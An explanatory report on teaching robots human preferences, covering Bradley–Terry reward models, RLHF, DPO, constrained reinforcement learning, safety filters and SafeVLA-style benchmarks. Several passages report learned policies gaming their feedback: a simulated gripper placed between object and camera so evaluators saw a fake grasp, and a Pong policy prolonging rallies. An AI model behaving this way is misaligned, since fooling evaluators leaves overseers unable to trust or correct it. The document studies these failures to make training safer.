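# Teaching robots human preferences without dangerous trial and error

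## How machines learn from human comparisons

Preference learning trains a machine from people's choices. A person looks at two examples of the machine's behaviour and marks the better one, and a training algorithm uses many such choices to make the preferred kind of behaviour more common. Developers use it to turn a language model, a program that continues text, into a chatbot that follows instructions. Robotics researchers are interested in it too, because much of what people want from a robot, such as a gentle grip or plenty of space around a child, is easy to recognise but hard to write down.

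A robot that learns by trial and error will make bad attempts, and because these are physical motions, they can break things or injure people nearby. Chatbots mostly avoid this problem because their bad attempts are text that nobody has to read.

### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A home robot putting mugs on a shelf receives an observation many times a second, made up of camera images, the positions of its own joints and an instruction. It responds to each observation with an action, such as a small movement of the wrist. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training it means adjusting the network's numerical parameters. With most policies, the network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities.

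A trajectory is a recorded run of observations and actions, such as everything from reaching for a mug to placing it on a shelf. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A rollout is a trajectory that the current policy produced, on a real robot or in a simulator, rather than one recorded while a person steered the arm.

In reinforcement learning, a robot receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and an algorithm changes the policy so that actions which led to a high total become more likely. Somebody has to specify the reward, and for most household tasks nobody knows how. A robot rewarded for the height of the mug may learn to hold it in the air forever, and one rewarded for contact between mug and shelf may learn to slam it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with cleaning a table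 and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

Demonstrations remove the need to write a reward, since the robot can copy what a person did. But someone has to perform the task through the robot's body, which is hard when that body has many joints and a shape unlike a person's. Judging takes less skill, since someone who could never steer the arm can still tell which of two attempts set the mug down more softly. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) observed the same with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

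### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs a number for any trajectory the robot might produce, including those that no person has watched. The usual way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every trajectory has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to the other:

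P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose trajectory A, in which the robot sets the mug down softly, scores 2, and trajectory B, in which it lets go slightly too early, scores 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

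A reward model is a neural network that produces such scores. Its training data are preference pairs, each consisting of two trajectories with one marked as better, and training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices that people made. For a single pair, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the network gives the preferred trajectory a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and the next update raises the preferred trajectory's score relative to the other's. Christiano and colleagues define a clip's score as the sum of the rewards at each step, so the network learns a reward for each step from judgements about whole clips.

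The Bradley–Terry formula makes the strong assumption that a single score underlies all of people's choices and that disagreement is noise around that score. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues added a constant 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. Other interpretations of a comparison lead to other formulas, but the rest of the standard method builds on Bradley–Terry.

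### Simulated robots, 2017

Researchers had trained policies from preferences before 2017, mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. While the policy practised in a simulator, a program sent pairs of segments from that practice to a person to compare. The system continually refitted the reward model to all the answers so far, and the policy practised against the model's latest scores. The program chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, but on some tasks this worked less well than choosing at random.

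The clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The learner had no access to the true reward for any of the eight simulated robot tasks, which included running, balancing a pendulum and reaching for a target. With 700 human comparisons per task, it still produced policies nearly as good as those trained on that reward. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, and an author judged the clips for two of the eight tasks, so the match is less exact than it sounds. On a four-legged figure, human judgements worked clearly better than artificial ones computed from the true reward. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the figure stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

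The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. No reward function for a backflip existed, so the researchers compared clips of the robot's movements themselves. After about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of practice in that time, because the simulator ran much faster than real time. It also reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip, though they judged the elegance themselves.

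Two failures matter later in this report. In one test, the team collected comparisons only at the start of training and then stopped updating the reward model. As the policy improved, it began to behave in ways unlike anything in the early clips, where the model's scores were unreliable, and the results were sometimes bizarre. In the video game Pong, for example, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on endlessly. In the other failure, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. OpenAI fixed this by drawing lines in the scene that made depth easier to see.

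### Three steps for language models

Ziegley and colleagues applied the method to text. Their policy was GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that had already learned to continue text from the web. The prompt x replaces the observation, and the answer y replaces the trajectory. Because the policy could already write, people only had to teach it which kind of writing they wanted, and 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a passage. The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, possibly because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their raters and collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the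 human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to instructions in general and called the result InstructGPT. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has three steps.

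Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrated answers. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to give those answers high probability. The equivalent for the mug robot is copying recorded runs in which a person steered the arm.

Next, the team had the contractors rank between four and nine of the fine-tuned model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons. The team fitted the reward model to these pairs with the same loss as above. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which sets a rough limit on how well any single score can predict their choices.

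Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. If π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, then the objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's answers, and it is zero when the policies are identical. β sets the size of the penalty for moving. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points of reward for an answer that has become ten times as likely as under the reference policy, and 1.15 points for one that has become 100,000 times as likely.

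Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it was trained on. They add that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues note that without it their policy would have drifted into incoherent text. The penalty only partly guards against the Pong problem, because it limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the scores.

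The results made RLHF the usual way to train chatbots. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

### Removing the reward model

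The reinforcement learning step in RLHF can be unstable, and it requires keeping several large networks in memory while the policy generates new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the objective above can be pursued without this step. The method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

The argument starts from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact formula.

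π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities again add up to one. If the reference policy finds two mug placements equally likely, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 1, the best policy makes the better placement e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the other. With β at 0.1 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

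r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the term with Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a prediction of human choices that contains the policy and the reference policy and no separate reward. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs, with y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one:

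loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both ratios are 1 and the implied probability of every human choice is 50%. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred placement and halves that of the rejected one, the implied probability of the human choice rises to 67% with β at 0.5. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

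In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. The two methods are equivalent in their ideal solution, but the trained policies can differ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO keeps two networks in memory, compared with four for classic RLHF, but is more sensitive to wrong labels and does worse on prompts unlike those in its data. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, without checking what the updated policy produces. This is a weakness for a chatbot but attractive for a robot, because nothing has to move while the policy trains. Researchers have since adapted the loss to robot actions.

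### Back to robots

Researchers continued to work on preference learning for robots while most of the attention was on text. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes work in which people wearing a lower-body exoskeleton gave preferences and ratings that taught the machine which gait suited them. But the method used for language models starts from a broadly competent policy, and robots had none. Kadam and Parsa (2026) recount in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that researchers had traditionally trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models.

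Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, changed that. Developers take a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to output robot actions. *RT-2* (2023) introduced the term. It describes a Google system that represents robot actions as text tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and was trained on web data and robot trajectories together. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. One component turns the camera image into numerical vectors, another converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model outputs the action. Given a picture of the kitchen and the words "put the blue mug on the top shelf", the model would output the mug robot's next arm movement.

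Later designs usually predict a short chunk of future actions at once, which keeps small errors from building up. Many also replace action tokens with diffusion or flow matching, which refine random noise into a smooth motion over several steps.

Developers normally train a VLA by imitation. *Pri4R* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to make the demonstrated chunks of action as probable as possible given what the robot observed. This is supervised fine-tuning, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes it as the dominant approach and says that when developers use reinforcement learning, they mostly add it on top. Kadam and Parsa still give supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default way to adapt a VLA, and say that reinforcement learning from deployed robots has only recently become practical at scale.

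A VLA trained only by imitation is at roughly the same stage as GPT-3 after training on its contractors' demonstrations. It also has the flaws that led Stiennon and colleagues to look beyond imitation for text. Imitation doesn't distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, and it copies poor examples along with good ones. On a robot, a slightly odd wrist angle and a slightly loose grip can count the same in the training loss, though only the loose grip drops the mug. More demonstrations help, but Bıyık says each new task usually requires hundreds from experts, which is more than a household can supply. Choosing the better of two attempts is far easier for a person, but each choice conveys much less information than a demonstration, and Bıyık warns that a robot may need even more rounds of interaction to learn from choices.

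## Why a chatbot's training method is risky on a robot

Someone who wants to train a household robot the way OpenAI trained InstructGPT has to assume five things:

1. People can judge the outputs.
2. Candidate outputs are cheap to produce.
3. Bad candidates do no harm.
4. The pretrained model already produces some good candidates.
5. Training can trace a judgement of the whole output to the parts that earned it.

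All five assumptions are roughly true of text. On a real robot, two of them fail because trials are expensive and bad ones can do harm. The other three hold for some tasks but not others. A simulator makes trials cheap and harmless again, but the robot then learns only what the simulator models accurately.

### Judging, cost, skill and credit

People can judge a motion well when they can see what matters about it, but a camera doesn't show how hard an arm presses. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and used a program to check each rollout against rules for unsafe events, such as excessive contact force or a shove to a neighbouring object. Fifteen of the policies completed more than 90% of the tasks, yet 18–28% of their rollouts broke at least one rule. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful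 rollouts broke one. Some of the rules are strict, but a person comparing two videos would see a mug on the shelf in both and could easily miss that one arm had pressed on the furniture with 201 newtons and the other with 500.

Producing examples to compare takes much longer on a real robot than with a language model, which can write nine answers to a prompt in seconds. To collect one preference pair in *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator watches the robot and stops it when it makes a mistake. The robot moves back to an earlier pose, and the operator puts the objects back where they were, using an earlier camera image shown in a virtual-reality headset. The operator then steers the arm through the correct motion. Because robot time was scarce, the team compared versions of its training loss on only one of its four tasks.

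Whether a pretrained robot policy already produces good attempts depends on the task. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separate project from SafeVLA-Bench, started from SPOC, a policy that had learned simulated household tasks by imitation. SPOC picked up an object in front of it 86% of the time, found an object somewhere in the home 43% of the time, and found and fetched one 14% of the time. If attempts are independent, two fetching attempts will both fail 74% of the time. A person can still say which failure came closer, but the policy sees few successes.

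The last assumption is doubtful even for chatbots, since a rater gives one verdict on a whole answer. It is more doubtful for a robot that acts ten times a second, because one verdict on a 20-second run covers 200 actions. The mug may fall several seconds after the loose grip that caused it. If training makes the whole rejected run less likely, it also discourages the good actions in it. Wu and colleagues say that comparing whole trajectories weakens the learning signal at each step for VLAs that generate motion by flow matching.

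### Harm from trying

The assumption about harm matters most, because a robot makes its bad attempts in a room that may contain glass, hot water and people.

Trial risk is the harm a robot may do while learning by trying actions. Researchers call the problem of limiting this risk "safe exploration". It is difficult because reinforcement learning discourages a bad action only after the robot has tried it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that must drive off a cliff to learn not to.

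A reward model doesn't remove the problem, because the policy still has to produce rollouts for the model to score. Training also pushes the policy towards any behaviour that the model scores too highly, as happened with the endless rallies in Pong. On a robot, nobody sees such an error until the arm has already moved strangely.

Trial risk is distinct from the harm a finished policy does after deployment. A robot could break forty mugs in a laboratory and then work safely for years, or learn without an accident in an empty laboratory and then hurt a child in a kitchen. Developers can test a finished policy before they release it, but during learning the policy changes with every update, and nobody knows yet how the latest version behaves. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, separates methods meant to ensure safety only once training has settled on a policy from those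 meant to ensure it during training as well.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm. If the robot drops a spoon, someone can pick it up and start the next trial. A broken mug costs money, but a laboratory can buy spares in advance. A burned hand can't be undone or replaced, so no sensible plan for trials would accept one. This difference doesn't show up in a simulator, where a reset restores everything.

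How often an accident happens affects whether developers see it during testing. A robot may lightly bump a cupboard in one run out of ten, so a team can count the bumps and watch the number fall. It may spill boiling water only once in 50,000 runs, and the team may never see that happen before the robot is in people's homes. The spill can be the larger danger even though it adds almost nothing to the average number of accidents.

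### What a run of clean trials proves

If one trial in 500 breaks something and training takes 10,000 trials, the robot will break about 20 things, and probably between 11 and 29. Broken mugs only cost money, but if one trial in 500 would injure someone, the training should not be started.

A developer might run some trials first to see how dangerous the robot is. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all go well is:

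P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

If 300 trials pass without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a robot with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. A 1% rate would still mean about 100 breakages in 10,000 rollouts. If the true rate is one in 500, there is a 55% chance that 300 trials show no failure.

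If a robot completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. It would therefore need about 1,500 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 500, and about 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000. At one trial a minute, 300,000 trials would take 208 days without a break.

Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and neither the policy nor the kitchen changes. But training is meant to change the policy, so after each update the clean trials are evidence about the old one. They apply to the new policy to the extent that the two behave alike, which is one reason to keep each update small.

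### A limit on expected cost

The standard formal answer is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning: in each state the robot takes an action, which determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version, which Eitan Altman set out in a book in 1999, adds a cost c for unsafe events and a limit d on how much cost to expect:

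maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over the runs the policy might produce. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and limit.

The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, but somebody has to guess the size of the penalty. If the penalty for breaking a mug is too small, the robot will break mugs to save time. If it is too large, the robot may learn to stay still. Rahtz and colleagues had this problem when they trained a comparison system by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulated arena with a cliff edge. A penalty of 1 for falling off worked, but with penalties of 5 or 10 the training no longer settled on a policy. With a constraint, the developer chooses how much harm is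 tolerable and the algorithm works out the size of the penalty.

A policy can obey the limit and still do harm. If c is 1 when something breaks and 0 otherwise, d is 0.002, and we ignore the discount, a policy that breaks something in one run out of 500 meets the limit exactly, so the limit permits all 20 breakages in the earlier example. Because the limit applies to the average, it also doesn't restrict how harm is spread across runs. A limit of one collision per run allows a robot that brushes the wall once in every run, but also one that behaves perfectly for 99 runs and then collides 100 times in the next. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the constraint guarantees nothing about any single trajectory. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ at 0.99, a breakage at step 200 counts only 13% as much as one at the start.

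A careful choice of penalties can turn the limit into one on the probability of harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for runs of T + 1 steps. Each unsafe step has a penalty of 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step has a penalty of −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, so the chance that a run contains any unsafe step is also at most δ. This guarantee is more useful, but a δ of 0.002 still allows harm in an average of up to 20 runs out of 10,000. Setting δ to zero would forbid harm altogether, but no number of trials could confirm that a policy met that standard.

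The trials themselves are a separate problem, because the constraint applies to the final policy and the robot has to run many others before finding it. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that its learning algorithm ensures safety only when it converges, not while it is learning. Such algorithms usually estimate a policy's expected cost by running it, so they can detect that a policy exceeds the limit only after it has done the damage.

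Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy along the way close to the limit. Before each update, their algorithm uses rollouts from the current policy to estimate how a nearby policy would change the expected reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the best estimated reward among those that meet two conditions: the estimated cost is within d, and the KL divergence from the current policy is at most a small number s. These estimates are good only for small changes, so the team also worked out how wrong they can be:

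expected cost of the next policy ≤ d + √(2s) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The term ε is the most that following the new policy for one step, instead of the old one, can change the expected cost in any state. With γ at 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the excess by 10,000. If s is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the formula guarantees only that the cost stays below d + 140. The real excess can be far smaller, and Achiam and colleagues report that the method enforced its constraints on simulated walking robots. But their proof is a weak reason to let a robot practise near people. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) adds that errors in the method's approximations force it to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps may not always work well in practice. The method also limits only the average cost of each policy, so a single trial can go badly wrong.

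### Overriding single actions

A safety filter is a program between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that it classes as unsafe. It can protect even the first trial because it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

One common design uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if:

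h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

Suppose h is the distance from the gripper to the nearest person minus 20 centimetres, and α is 0.1. When the gripper is 30 centimetres away, h is 10, and the next action may bring it at most 1 centimetre closer. At 21 centimetres, it may move only 1 millimetre closer. If the policy proposes a larger movement, the filter replaces it with the most similar one it allows. The gripper slows as it approaches the person and stays at least 20 centimetres away.

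*VLSA* (2025) adds a filter to vision-language-action models without retraining them. It argues that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft goal, so the robot's behaviour depends on a model's probabilistic outputs, whereas a filter enforces an explicit physical limit at every step.

The filter in the example can enforce that limit reliably only if it knows accurately where the person is and how the arm will respond to a command. A 10-centimetre error in the person's position removes half of the margin. If the person reaches towards the robot, the arm may not be able to back away fast enough. A filter that measures only distance to people also won't stop the robot from tilting a cup of hot tea over someone's lap.

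A filter can also interfere with learning, because the robot never observes what a blocked action would have done. Unless training penalises blocked proposals, the policy may keep making them, which would be dangerous if somebody later removed the filter. A person with a stop button can catch hazards that no formula describes, but only if they react in time.

### SafeVLA

SafeVLA applies the constrained approach to a vision-language-action model (VLA). Zhang and colleagues did all the training in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes, using 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 three-dimensional objects. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in sequence. The simulator supplied the reward and the costs, so nobody compared attempts.

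The team wrote rules for five kinds of unsafe event:

- The robot gets stuck or keeps colliding in a tight corner.
- It hits something that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- It damages fragile things close to the object it is handling.
- It knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- It touches dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Each violation costs 1. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a price for violations that changes during training. After each round, it updates the price:

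λ ← λ + 0.035 × (average cost per run − limit)

The limit for the finding task was about 2.3 violations per run. If the average is 12, the penalty weight λ rises by 0.34, so unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily in the next round. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls and training puts more emphasis on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that this gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty weight that met the same limit.

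They compared the result with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the same kind of policy for task success alone. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

| Task | SPOC (imitation only) | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 43%, 13.5 | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86%, 10.3 | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
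| Find and fetch | 14%, 14.0 | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

Training for success alone made the fetching robot far better at its task but tripled its safety violations. Across the three tasks, SafeVLA had 83.58% fewer violations than FLaRe, and its success rate was about three percentage points higher on average. SafeVLA still had eight violations per fetching run, which would be far too many in a home.

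Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's final violation count, rather than at a level of harm they judged acceptable. They also counted every violation equally, which they describe as a simple baseline, and acknowledge that real use needs weights for severity. Their breakdown by type of hazard shows why weights matter. Total violations fell from 12.0 per run under FLaRe to 1.8 under SafeVLA, mostly because the robot collided less in corners and with things out of view, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 per run to 0.065. These numbers are small and the difference may be chance, but a limit on total violations counts touching a stove the same as bumping into a wall.

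The training also shows that a constraint can fail to prevent unsafe behavior while a robot is learning. Violations usually fell below the limit after about a million steps, so the robot exceeded the limit for much of the time before that. These violations hurt nobody because they happened in a simulator. The simulator also made it possible to train for 15 million steps on the simpler tasks and 25 million on fetching. At one action per second, 15 million steps would take a real robot 174 days. The team ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking things up, but they report no success or violation rates for it.

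Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a price on expected cost leaves occasional serious violations in place and can make a robot timid everywhere. Their method estimates how safe the worst moment will be from here on if the robot acts as safely as it can:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over t of γ^t · ℓ(s_t)

Here ℓ is a safety margin, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. Because V depends on the minimum, a hundred safe steps can't make up for one crash. A neural network learns to estimate a version of V for each action. The policy trains on the task alone where the estimate is well above zero, and elsewhere it trains only to get back to safety.

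Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with a camera-based filter on five simulated tasks, counting a run as a success only if it had no violations. On the fetching task, SafeVLA succeeded in 34% of runs and ShieldVLA in 49%. The filter had a lower safety cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks but fewer successes on four of them, which fits the worry that filters make robots too cautious. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same safety estimate but used it as a penalty in every state, the success rate on a navigation task fell from 54% to 33%, so separating the two kinds of training seems to matter. But ShieldVLA's safety estimates come from a learned network that can be wrong, and Tayal and Nambi have yet to test the method on a physical robot.

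### Unwritten rules and untried actions

All of these methods need someone to state what counts as unsafe. For example, SafeVLA's rule for corners records a violation if the robot has collided and can reach few of the places within a certain radius. Checking this requires a complete map, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

In their benchmark, Fan and colleagues count contact above 200 newtons as unsafe, a limit they adapted from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The robot also must not move a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres or tilt what it carries by more than 15 degrees. The tilt rule can't apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack, so the rules need a list of exceptions. If a task combines two jobs and one requires tilting, the program drops the rule for the whole run and may miss a spill during the other job.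 The benchmark has no rules for heat, spilled liquid or closeness to people, because its simulated scenes contain no people and each of these hazards would need additional sensor signals.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their five rules were too narrow by asking GPT-4, a language model, to suggest more from records of unsafe behaviour. SafeVLA did well on the five new rules, with 0.5 violations per run against 11.1 for FLaRe. But the old rules already covered over 95% of the events the new ones picked up, so this was a weak test of unfamiliar hazards. The records also came from the simulator, so they can't include hazards it doesn't record.

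Rules against harm can also reward a robot for doing nothing. *ManiGuard* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, tested policies on its tasks without further training. In half to four-fifths of each policy's apparently safe runs, the robot never engaged with an object relevant to the task. Developers therefore have to measure safety and success together. Rahtz and colleagues note that the rules may be difficult or impossible to write for many real tasks, and they have people judge examples instead.

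Even with perfect rules, a robot that never tries an action learns nothing direct about its effects. If it has never carried a full cup quickly, it has no data on what speed causes a spill. *Assured RL* (2020) aims for constraints that hold at every step, but its algorithm needs some violations to learn from first. It starts by allowing every action in every state, then removes an action once experience shows that it leads to a violation. It also treats a state with no allowed actions left as unsafe, so it gradually learns to stop a run well before any damage.

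SafeVLA also depended on bad experiences. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its violations on an object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per run and its success rate fell from 87% to 65%. Tayal and Nambi say their method needs enough practice near the boundary of danger, which is hard to arrange when unsafe events are very rare. On a real robot, developers would want to avoid this kind of practice most.

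*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) states that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how actions change the world. That knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the robot's own trials. Rahtz and colleagues note that earlier methods assumed access to things such as a list of unsafe states, a safe policy to start from, or a separate system that can tell whether an action is safe. Their own method needs a person who can recognise when a run is heading for trouble, and that person judges imagined runs before the robot tries them.

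## What a comparison of two motions says

Replacing written rules with a person's judgement works only if the training algorithm interprets that judgement correctly. When someone watches two short clips of the mug robot and marks the first as better, they may mean that more good things happened or that the robot made better decisions. When clips are short, the one with more good events may not be the one with better decisions, so an algorithm built on the wrong meaning may learn the wrong goal.

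### Summed reward and regret

The method Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 assumes that people compare clips by their summed reward, the total of the rewards at each step. Researchers also call this total the partial return, because a clip covers only part of a run.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until the mug is on the shelf, a common way to encourage speed. The gripper starts ten steps from the shelf. In clip A it moves three steps towards the shelf, and in clip B it moves three steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −3, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but almost everyone would choose A.

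Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning the value a robot loses by not acting as well as possible. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward the robot could still collect from situation s. When each action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

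V* is −10 at ten steps from the shelf. Clip A ends seven steps away, where V* is −7, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. Clip B ends thirteen steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6. Each step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the regret, one for the step and one for going back. If regrets replace sums in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, people should choose A with probability σ(6), or 99.8%.

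Knox and colleagues also give an example involving danger. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward and the first clip ends before the crash. But the first clip also has much higher regret, and most people would presumably prefer the second.

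Regret and summed reward predict the same preference between two clips if both clips start in the same situation, run until the task is over, and involve no chance. The choice between regret and summed reward therefore matters most for short clips, which are also the quickest to judge.

Chance complicates the definition. A careful grasp may fail because the mug was unexpectedly wet, and the formula above would count that bad luck as regret. The general version compares V* with the expected result of each action, so it judges the decision rather than the outcome:

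regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly afterwards. The advantage of the action is Q* minus V*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

### Which reading fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both readings on 50 people recruited online. The task was to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Most steps cost a dollar, hitting a sheep cost 50 dollars, and reaching the destination earned 50 dollars. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Their comparisons gave 1,812 usable choices.

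The team measured how well each reading predicted people's choices, using the same loss that trains a reward model. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward gave 0.62 and regret 0.57. Summed reward typically gave a probability of about 54% to the choice a person made, and regret about 57%. Regret fitted better, but both left a lot unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the clip that ended in a more promising position.

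The team then learned rewards from the choices. With fewer than about 100 comparisons, the regret version produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward version. With about 180 or more, both always did. The team had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward version, because without them it drove worse than a van moving at random.

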